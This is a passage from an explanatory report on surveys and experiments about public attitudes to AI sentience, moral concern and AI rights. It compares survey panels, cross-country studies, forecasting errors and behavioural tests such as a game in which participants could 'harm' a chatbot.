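| Caution (support for bans) | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.17 |
| Perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.17 |
| Support for policies and campaigns that protect sentient AIs | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.16 |
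| Moral treatment of sentient AIs | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.14 |

In the largest of the Corion experiments, describing an AI as sentient raised support for treating AIs morally by 0.28 standard deviations. Changing the panel shifted moral concern by more than that, but it shifted the moral treatment index, which is closer to what the experiment measured, by less.

The samples also differed in how many people thought that sentient AI already exists. In the Ipsos sample, 17% thought that some current AI is sentient and 45% thought that none is, compared with 11% and 64% on Prolific. Yet Prolific users were more likely to say that AI could ever be sentient (41% to 35%), and they were less often unsure on both questions.

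### Why matching the demographics doesn't close the gap

The Prolific sample matched the census well on age and sex, and roughly on ethnicity and region. It differed from the Ipsos sample in other ways:

| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 10% | 1% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot/AI | 29% | 64% |
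| Had none of the listed experiences with robots/AIs | 48% | 16% |
| Average politics (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |

(The comparison on religion omits groups that make up 5% of a sample or less, which apparently includes the Ipsos sample's atheists, so the true gap is probably a little smaller.)

Pauketat and colleagues tested whether these differences explain the gap in moral concern. They used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which estimates how much of a gap between two groups comes from the traits on which they differ.

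Suppose that 30% of one panel and 60% of another use chatbots, and that users in both panels score half a point higher on moral concern than non-users. From that 30-point difference in use alone, the second panel should score 0.15 points higher (0.30 × 0.5). If it actually scores 0.40 points lower, chatbot use can't be the reason. Under this method, chatbot use has a share of −0.15 ÷ 0.40, or about −38%, which is negative because it predicts a gap in the opposite direction.

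The decomposition does the same for every measured trait and adds up the shares. For moral concern, differences in demographics and experience with AI accounted for 4.3% of the 0.43-point gap between the samples, or about 0.02 points. If the two samples had matched on all these traits, the expected gap would still have been about 0.41 points.

Exposure to AI predicted a gap in the opposite direction, as in the example. People who read or watched more about AI tended to have more moral concern for it, and the Prolific sample had more of these people, but it still scored lower. Based on all the measured traits, Prolific users should have scored about 0.23 points higher than the Ipsos sample on the moral treatment of sentient AIs. They scored 0.19 points lower, so the traits' share of the gap was −120%.

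Pauketat and colleagues conclude that Prolific results would be hard to adjust to match the Ipsos ones. Giving more weight to people without a degree, or screening out heavy users of AI, would leave most of the gap in place and could widen it.

The unexplained part could come from anything the survey didn't measure, such as why people join a platform or how carefully they read. It could also come from how they use answer scales. The Ipsos sample scored higher on all six indices, which include both support for protecting AIs and support for banning them. But in the 2023 AIMS supplement, people who favoured the bans tended to show less concern for AIs. If the samples differed only in how much they liked AI, the Ipsos sample should have scored higher on one kind of support and lower on the other. A stronger habit of agreeing, or of choosing high numbers, would raise both. This is only a guess,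 but reversed versions of the items could test it.

The Ipsos sample probably represents the public better because the researchers matched it to the census on more traits. But both samples include only people who sign up to take surveys. In an online discussion of the results, Pauketat and colleagues declined to say that either sample was better. They estimated that Ipsos costs 40–50% more and takes perhaps twice as long. In a customer story from Prolific, Pauketat reports that she has typically collected her data there within 24 hours, which helps explain why so many researchers use it.

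### What carries over from a Prolific experiment

Much of the evidence on wording and descriptions comes from Prolific participants. The conjoint experiment on eleven features, the Corion vignettes and the test of human-like language all used Prolific, as did the surveys by Dreksler and colleagues and by Martínez and Winter. The averages in these studies may not match those of the US public. If the AIMS comparison is a guide, they will often be too low for both concern about AI and support for bans.

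The study in which people rated a human-like AI close to an ant also recruited its participants through Prolific. The wider public might rate such an AI somewhat higher, but a difference like the 5-point gap on the mind perception index would not raise its rating from near an ant's to a chimpanzee's.

The *effect* of a wording or description is the difference between two groups in the same sample, so an estimate of it can be accurate even when the sample's levels of agreement differ from the public's. If 50% of Prolific users agree with one version of a statement and 40% with another, and the figures for the public are 60% and 50%, the effect is 10 points in both populations.

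This fails if a wording affects some kinds of people more than others and the sample has the wrong mix of them. The difference in AI use between the two AIMS samples is large enough for this to matter. Imagine that adding the word "sentient" raises agreement by 20 points among people who have never had a conversation with an AI and by 5 points among those who have:

- On Prolific, where 64% have had one, the average effect is 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 20 = 10.4 points.
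- In the Ipsos sample, where 29% have had one, it is 0.29 × 5 + 0.71 × 20 = 15.7 points.

The word would raise agreement in both experiments, but by different amounts. If the word instead raised agreement by 10 points among people who had never talked to an AI and lowered it by 10 among the rest, agreement would seem to fall by about 3 points on Prolific and rise by about 4 in the Ipsos sample.

A wording effect can also shrink because people in one sample read less carefully and miss the changed word, or because nearly everyone already agrees. The AIMS comparison can't show how often any of this happens, because both samples answered the same versions of the questions. To find out, researchers would have to run the same split ballot on both panels.

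### Who gives AI more moral consideration

Pauketat and Anthis looked for psychological traits that predict moral consideration of AIs. They analysed answers from 283 US Prolific users, a fairly young and liberal group with an average age of 34. Four traits stood out:

- low "substratism", or prejudice against AIs because they are not made of biological material;
- identifying as a science-fiction fan;
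- "techno-animism", the belief that technology has something like a spirit or life of its own;
- positive emotions towards AIs, such as admiration and compassion.

Demographics and experience with AI explained 13% of the variation in one outcome, how far people excluded AIs from considerations of fairness. Adding the psychological traits raised the figure to 70%.

The 70% figure is less impressive than it looks because one of the substratism statements was "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Anyone who agrees with that has almost answered the question about fairness too. Science-fiction fandom is a more informative predictor, because being glad to be a fan doesn't commit anyone to a view about what AIs are owed. Perceived threat and negative emotions such as fear predicted less than the researchers had expected, which counts against the idea that people withhold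 concern from AI mainly because it frightens them.

Younger people gave AIs more consideration:

| Average score | Age 18–25 | 26–41 | 42–57 | 58–76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI rights policies (1–5) | 2.68 | 2.63 | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| Future AIs' feelings are worth the same as human feelings (1–7) | 3.61 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 1.84 |
| Breadth of moral circle, across 12 humans and nonhumans (0–36) | 17.7 | 17.1 | 17.9 | 15.9 |
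| Number of people | 81 | 131 | 49 | 22 |

The age groups did not differ significantly in how broad their moral circles were, so the older groups seem to have been less sympathetic to AIs in particular. Even the youngest group averaged below the midpoint on both questions about AIs. The averages for the oldest group are rough because that group had only 22 people.

The 2024 AIMS data suggest a similar pattern in a much larger sample. The signs of the shares in the decomposition imply that older respondents had less moral concern for AIs and gave less support to treating sentient AIs well. Conservatives also gave less support to treating them well. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the support score fell by about 0.16 points for each step towards the conservative end of the five-point scale, or about 0.65 points across the whole scale. These estimates hold other traits constant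 and depend on the model.

This political difference doesn't appear on every question. In the June 2026 poll that offered a choice between a tool and a rights-holder, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to favour rights.

People who had more contact with AI were also more favourable in both studies. In the 2022 study, people who more often used AI or followed it in the media expected future AIs to have more of a mind and were less likely to exclude AIs from considerations of fairness. In the 2024 data, people who read or watched more about AI were more supportive of treating sentient AIs well and less supportive of the bans. As with ChatGPT users, it isn't clear whether contact makes people more sympathetic or sympathetic people seek it out.

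### Japan and the United States

The most detailed comparison between countries comes from Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*. They surveyed 1,802 adults in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants read 13 short scenarios in which someone hurts or insults a robot, for example by firing a pellet gun at it, and rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable this was.

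Japanese participants judged the mistreatment less acceptable by 0.54 standard deviations, a sizeable gap. But two samples of Americans differed by 0.45 standard deviations on moral concern in the AIMS comparison, so a difference between countries is hard to interpret unless researchers recruit the same way in both. Ikari and colleagues used the research firm Qualtrics in both countries, which helps, but its panels may still reach different kinds of people in each.

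Another possibility is that the Japanese participants judged bad behaviour more strictly whoever the victim was. The survey had no matching scenarios about humans or ordinary objects, so it can't rule this out. Ikari and colleagues did control for how much empathy people said they feel for others, and the Americans rated themselves as more empathetic.

Religious belief had opposite associations in the two countries. More religious Americans showed slightly less moral care for robots, and more religious Japanese people slightly more. Broader values mattered more than religiosity:

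- In the United States, people who placed humans at the centre of the world showed less care for robots (a standardised coefficient of −0.22). In Japan the link was close to zero, and the paper's text and its printed coefficient disagree about the direction.
- In Japan, people with more animistic habits, such as feeling attached to objects as they would to people, showed more care for robots (+0.19). In the United States they showed slightly less (−0.06).

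Average scores for animistic habits did not differ significantly between the countries, although commentators often attribute Japanese warmth towards robots to greater animism. The countries did differ in how those habits related to care for robots.

Behaviour toward robots may also differ between countries. AlphaGalileo's *Philosophy*, a science-news release about a 2025 study by Karpus and colleagues, reports that people in the United States and Europe took advantage of robots significantly more often than people in Japan. The researchers suggest that guilt explains the difference, since people in Japan felt as guilty about exploiting a well-meaning robot as about exploiting a person.

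### Seventy countries and seven languages

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, covers far more countries in its Global Dialogues. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% of people worldwide have felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious".

This question asks about more than one thing at once, so someone whose chatbot correctly guessed that they were sad can answer yes without thinking the chatbot is conscious. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* nevertheless opens with the claim that one in three people "believe that their AI might be conscious", a figure that appears to come from the same answers.

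CIP also found large differences between cultures. In Arabic-speaking regions, 93–100% of participants agreed that they would always see AI as a "well-oiled machine" and did not believe it was conscious, compared with 19–22% in Southern Europe.

Some of these groups must have been small. CIP reports more than 6,000 participants over seven rounds in 2025, or around 900 per round. If they were spread evenly over 70 countries, each country would have had about 12 participants per round. A gap of more than 70 points is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 30 people in each group, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

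CIP calls its participants a representative sample of the globe. According to its *Global Dialogues* page, CIP runs the project with the discussion platform Remesh and with Prolific, which sets the quotas. In the United States, where researchers could check, Prolific's quotas did not prevent a 9-point gap on the ban. In countries where few people take online studies, those who do may be even less typical of the population.

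Language adds another problem. CIP asks its questions in seven languages across 70 countries, so many people presumably answer in a second language. By comparison, the United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* used 36 languages for 21 countries. CIP translates its questions automatically, and people then adapt the translations.

The central terms are hard to translate. French *conscience* and Spanish *conciencia* mean both consciousness and moral conscience, so asking whether an AI has either could sound like asking whether it knows right from wrong. The Japanese word *kokoro* covers heart, mind and feelings, while English surveys try to separate thinking from feeling. "Sentience" is unfamiliar even to many English speakers, and a translator may have to replace it with a phrase about feeling or sensation. CIP's idiom "well-oiled machine" praises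 smooth running in English but could sound odd, or merely mechanical, in another language. The translation of this phrase might explain some of the gap between Arabic-speaking regions and Southern Europe.

Ikari and colleagues took more care over this than most by showing everyone the same three humanoid robots at the start and asking them to imagine robots like these. An earlier study had found that Japanese and Western participants reacted similarly to these three robots. The precaution was sensible, because 83% of participants in Japan and 76% in the United States chose a humanoid robot when picking a picture of a typical robot.

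Pictures can't solve the problem for a word like "conscious", and even an accurately translated question can measure something different in another country. Religious belief and attendance at religious places correlated fairly well in the American sample (0.43) but hardly at all in the Japanese one (0.15). Ikari and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may visit a shrine for sightseeing or to pray for their family without holding particular beliefs.

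Researchers could measure the effect of translation with a split ballot, randomly assigning bilingual people to answer in one language or the other. Nationality could not then explain a difference between the two groups' answers. None of these multi-country projects appears to have done this.

### How American the evidence is

Nearly all the available percentages on respect, legal rights, personhood and bans for AI come from US adults, as do most of the experiments on wording and description. The results from Japan concern the mistreatment of robots, and those from Global Dialogues mostly concern belief in AI consciousness and emotional relationships with AI. Neither set of results can show whether people outside the US would also support respect for a sentient AI while refusing it legal rights.

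There is a little evidence on rights from elsewhere. *Earning Their Rights!* (Schenk and Müller, 2025) studied moral rights for AI with a large random sample in Switzerland and a convenience sample. The random sample has the advantage of not depending on who chose to join a panel. An earlier student survey, *Between Adoption and Doubt* (Schenk, Müller and Keiser), found that students were reluctant to attribute moral worth or moral rights to AI, although one in five would ask it for moral advice.

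International data on other attitudes to AI are plentiful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks opinion in more than 30 countries on matters such as jobs, trust and regulation. Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic, while North America and Europe are more sceptical. If moral concern for AI varied as much as optimism does, American figures would be a poor guide to opinion in other countries.

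Researchers outside the United States often study Americans too. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), a study from a Swedish institute, found that its 589 participants, all in the United States, strongly rejected deceiving AI systems or forcing them to do things.

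## How firm the answers are

Even a poll with a perfect national sample can record opinions that people formed while reading the question. Few people have had to decide whether a machine with feelings should be able to sue. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, warns that attitudes may be "particularly malleable" because many people haven't thought deeply about the subject.

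Someone with a settled attitude should give much the same answer next month, under any fair wording, and stand by it even when that requires them to give something up. If they are improvising, their answer may be different next week, and a vivid news story or a favourite politician could quickly change their mind.

Steady poll results don't show whether people have settled attitudes or pick an answer afresh each time. Suppose 38 out of 100 people agree with a statement in January and 38 agree in June. If their attitudes are settled, these are the same 38 people. If everyone picks afresh, with a 38% chance of agreeing, only about 14 people agree both times (0.38 × 0.38), but the total is still about 38. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask the same people again, and each wave of AIMS questions new people.

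Most people are probably somewhere in between. They may have settled inclinations, such as a dislike of cruelty and a wish to keep humans in charge, and improvise when a survey asks about contracts or legal standing. That would explain why surveys repeatedly find more support for protection from cruelty than for civil rights, while the level of support varies so much with the question. It also fits the experiment by Lima and colleagues, in which a minute and a half of reading raised support for AI rights but didn't change most opponents' minds.

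### Three waves of AIMS

Answers to the broadest AIMS question about AI sentience hardly changed over the three waves:

| "Do you think it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient?" | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| No | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| Not sure | 42% | 38% | 40% |

The changes in the "yes" answers are small enough to be chance.

The indices of mind perception and moral concern are more sensitive because they average many ratings. Anthis and colleagues reported that both rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. Pauketat and colleagues charted the indices across all three waves but said the trends "should be interpreted with caution".

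Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. Based on the spread of the 2024 answers, chance could plausibly explain a change between two waves of up to about 2 points on the mind perception index or 0.08 points on the moral concern index. But the Ipsos and Prolific samples that year differed by more than twice those amounts. Even a slight shift between waves in the mix of people on the commercial panels could therefore look like a change in public opinion.

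Because the series has only three waves, one unusual sample can create or hide a trend. The series ends in late 2024, and later polls can't extend it because they asked different questions.

### How forecasters misjudged the public

In March 2022, before the first AIMS results came out, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the answers to five questions, with between 30 and 47 people forecasting each one. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) compares their predictions with the results.

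The last column of the table is calculated from the published "no opinion" rates, which ranged from 9.5% to 16.9% on the four agree-disagree items.

| 2021 AIMS question | Median forecast | Published result | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sentience could ever be possible | 39% | 35% | 35% |
| Support for a global ban on developing AI sentience | 24% | 58% | 48% |
| Support for legal rights for sentient AIs | 15% | 37% | 32% |
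| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world | 4% | 30% | 27% |
| AIs may be harmful to future generations | 66% | 69% | 63% |

The forecasters came close on whether AI sentience is possible and on whether AI may harm future people. They underestimated agreement on the other three items by more than 20 points.

Part of the forecasting error may come from how the results were calculated. Metaculus asked what percentage of US adults agreed, but the published results leave out people with no opinion. Including them narrows the three large gaps and turns the small underestimate on harm into a small overestimate. Support for the ban was still about twice the forecast, and the forecast for AI welfare was still far too low.

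The Sentience Institute researchers who wrote the questions also made predictions before collecting the data. For each of 77 items, they gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Well-judged ranges would have contained about 62 of the results, but theirs contained 53. The result was above the range for 18 items and below it for 6, so the researchers mostly guessed too low, as the Metaculus forecasters had.

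The forecasters may have misjudged how people answer surveys more than what people believe. About 27% of respondents agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world, but only 18% thought that any existing AI was sentient, so at least 9% agreed without saying that any existing AI was sentient. A few may have worried about AIs that might be sentient, and others may have misread "the welfare of robots/AIs". It is hard to believe that so many people had a settled belief in 2021 that AI welfare was so important.

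If people were making up answers on the spot, or agreeing out of politeness, a forecaster who tried to guess their convictions would have underestimated how many would agree. The 15% forecast for legal rights was far below the AIMS result but close to the 11% in the June 2026 poll, where people had to choose between rights and human control. This doesn't excuse the error, since the forecasters knew the exact wording of the AIMS statement, but it suggests that their picture of public opinion was less wrong than the table implies.

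### Giving up money to spare an AI

People can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, Allen and Caviola (2025) had 394 people recruited through Prolific play a game with ChatGPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to claim that it could suffer. In each of three rounds, participants could "harm" the AI for a small payment or leave it alone and forgo the money. If they harmed it, it described its pain at length and begged them to stop. If they didn't, it thanked them and described its relief.

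On average, participants harmed the AI in 1.8 of the three rounds. They gave up money in 40% of rounds, which could suggest reluctance. But in the other 60%, they accepted very little money to harm something that was begging for mercy, which could suggest willingness. The average could mean that nearly everyone harmed the AI once or twice, or that 60% of participants always harmed it and the others never did.

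The pleading did little to convince people that the AI could suffer. Caviola reports that participants rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 on average before the game and 15.1 after it, on a scale where 100 meant a capacity comparable to a human's. Most thought the AI was pretending.

Many of those who held back said that harming the AI was "just wrong", that it reflected bad character, or that it was a sign of someone who might hurt others. The last two reasons are about the player. They can lead people to spare an AI, but they aren't moral consideration in the strict sense, which means giving weight to the AI's interests for its own sake. Some participants may also have held back to avoid reading another page of begging or to look decent to the researchers.

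The game is therefore better evidence that people dislike acting cruelly than that they care about AI welfare. That dislike might disappear when they don't have to read the system's response to how they treat it, as when a company runs a million copies of a model overnight.

The stakes were also tiny. Someone who gives up a few cents to spare a chatbot won't necessarily pay more for a subscription, accept a less useful assistant or give up the power to switch a system off. Caviola suggests the harder test of whether people would give an AI companion resources they had meant for themselves or for relieving human suffering. The survey items that come closest to naming such a loss, like the one on re-programming a sentient AI without its consent, are among the less popular.

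### Does using a robot make it seem less worthy of concern?

People may also decide that something can't be harmed to avoid the burden of protecting it. Caviola notes that humans have often denied that animals have minds, particularly when admitting they do would challenge eating them. People could do the same with AI if acknowledging its feelings made services more expensive or obliged companies to pay AIs for their work.

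In an experiment with about 520 people in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), those who read about robots dying in hazardous work gave robots an average moral concern rating of 35. The average was 51 in the ordinary control group and 49 in a second control group, which apparently also read about robots dying but not about hazardous work. The gaps were 0.57 and 0.50 standard deviations, which is large for a change in what people read about a robot's job.

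People who read about hazardous work also thought robots less able to comprehend harm. This lower rating statistically accounted for about a quarter to a third of the drop in concern (4.2 of the 15.8 points relative to the ordinary control group and 5.0 of the 14.2 points relative to the other), so most of the drop must have had another cause.

According to the study, people deny that robots have minds when the robots are used for dangerous work, as they do with animals raised for food. But participants may instead have inferred that a machine engineers send to certain destruction is probably a simple one. To separate the two explanations, researchers could describe the robot's abilities in full and vary only whether the participant benefits from its work.

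### Concern for animals and what people buy

The gap between stated concern and behaviour is easiest to see with farmed animals. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 91% of the US public agreed that society should protect animals' welfare for its own sake. In the 2024 AIMS data, 86% of the Prolific sample and 90% of the Ipsos sample ate meat. The Dreksler survey also used Prolific, and if the 91% and 86% figures both held for one group of people, at least 77% of them would both support protecting animals' welfare and eat meat.

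People who express concern for animals can eat meat without flatly contradicting themselves, since they may want stricter rules for farms or may have been thinking of dogs when they answered. But cheap meat depends on conditions that many of its buyers would find upsetting. If people's strong concern for animals has so little effect on their diets, their weaker concern for AI may have even less effect on which software they use.

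Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025), in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, use the history of attitudes to animals to anticipate attitudes to AI. They look at psychological, social and economic influences, including the role people assign to a creature. Krawczyk, summarising the paper in *Weekly Psych Update*, gives the example of pigs and dogs. Both are intelligent, but people empathise much more with dogs, perhaps because they think of dogs as pets and pigs as livestock.

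The same split could arise among AI systems. In his essay *AI rights will divide us*, Caviola imagines companies ensuring that AI companions look happy, because customers care about them, while doing nothing for systems that work out of sight. If those hidden systems could suffer, their position would resemble that of factory-farmed animals.

The comparison with animals has several weak points:

- Most people already accept that a pig can feel pain, so they have to ignore or play down what they know. Most people doubt that any AI can feel, and may treat it as a tool with a clear conscience.
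- Pigs can't argue for better treatment. An AI can ask for protection in fluent English and might win supporters that way, although the begging in Allen and Caviola's game convinced few people.
- Eating meat requires killing an animal. Using an AI need not harm it, even if it is conscious, because engineers might be able to build systems that enjoy their work or feel nothing unpleasant. Protection could turn out to be cheap.
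- Farmed animals are no threat to human power. People may refuse freedom to an AI because they fear what it would do with it, a reason that hardly applies to pigs.

The first and last of these points suggest that people will do even less for AIs than for farmed animals, while the second and third suggest that they might do more. Nobody knows yet whether there will be a conscious AI, or how much people would have to give up to treat one well, so the animal case can't settle which is more likely. But it is a good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes people will act on what they say in surveys.

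In *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast interview with Caviola, host Calum Chace predicts that humanity will decide how to treat AIs by "revealed preference", meaning by what people do, regardless of what philosophers conclude. Caviola agrees, and says he studies public opinion partly to help society avoid seeing consciousness where there is none or missing it where it exists.

### The case for a sharp split

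Caviola's essay, which he replaced with a revised version in June 2026, predicts a period of confusion and disagreement over AI rights. He argues that companies will build human-like companions because people will pay for them, and that some buyers will want a companion that has real feelings and doesn't just imitate them. Many users will grow attached and come to believe that their companion deserves protection. When Replika's maker removed the companion app's erotic features, many users were distressed and compared the relationship to a human romance. The AIs may also ask for rights themselves.

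Other people will have strong reasons to resist. A company that owns AI workers would lose a lot of money if those workers owned themselves. People worried about safety may see AI autonomy as a step towards losing control. And if AIs could vote, they might soon outnumber human voters, because software is easy to copy.

This differs from an ordinary policy dispute because each side could believe that the other was about to cause a catastrophe. One side sees that refusing rights to AI systems could cause more suffering than humans have ever caused, while the other fears that granting them could end human control. Compromise is difficult when both sides see such high stakes, and there may be no authority to settle the facts, since the number of theories of consciousness keeps growing.

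Experts and the public may also disagree. In the PRISM interview, Caviola describes a survey of 67 experts. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that conscious computer systems with at least a human capacity for welfare are possible in principle. About 23% of the public think AI consciousness is possible in principle. Caviola acknowledges that the expert figure may be too high, because people who think AI consciousness is likely are more inclined to study it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has warned of serious discord between people who think AI is sentient and people who don't, according to Mind Matters' *Philosopher warns of social conflict over AI consciousness*.

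Surveys show wide disagreement, but people can disagree without caring much. About two fifths of AIMS respondents are unsure whether AI could ever be sentient, and they are unlikely to fight about it. Party politics could harden these views, though the June 2026 poll found no party divide. Caviola is more cautious in his 2025 paper than in his essay. He treats disagreement as one of three plausible outcomes, alongside lasting scepticism and gradual acceptance, and considers violent conflict unlikely.

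### The case for lasting refusal

Mike Noble, whose firm ran the June 2026 poll, expects people to keep refusing AIs rights. He told The Center Square that AIs becoming individuals with their own rights is "not going to happen anytime soon" and that people want to keep control of a tool.

The breakdown of his results supports him. Adults under 30 were the age group most in favour of rights or personhood, but only 21% of them chose that option. Among Black respondents, support was 24%, one of the highest figures for any group, but 62% said AI should always be a tool. A movement for AI rights would usually need its view to be popular in at least one large group, and no such group appeared in this poll.

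People may also refuse AI rights for several independent reasons. They may doubt that AI has feelings, fear what it would do with rights, not want to pay, or think only humans should have rights. New evidence about consciousness would weaken only the first reason. In AIMS, support for legal rights barely changed between the first two waves, even though chatbots had become famous between them.

Still, one poll can't show how people will react to AI systems they haven't encountered, and Noble's question had no option for modest protections. His prediction also covers only the near future. People's answers could change if millions came to rely on AI companions that seemed to care about them. Both predictions rest on the kind of informed judgement that was badly wrong in 2021.

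Noble and Caviola could both be right, since a large majority could keep refusing even during a bitter dispute. Only about 3% of the Ipsos sample in 2024 were vegetarian or vegan, yet campaigners have made the treatment of farmed animals a political issue. If a tenth of voters came to believe that companies were torturing conscious beings, they could cause a lot of conflict without coming close to winning a vote on personhood.

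The age gap may be an early clue to how opinion will develop. If under-30s made up about 15% of the poll's 2,585 respondents, the margin of error on their 21% would be roughly 4 points, so they probably favour rights more than voters as a whole. Support will rise slowly as they replace older voters if they keep that view as they age, but not if they give it up or were only improvising an answer.
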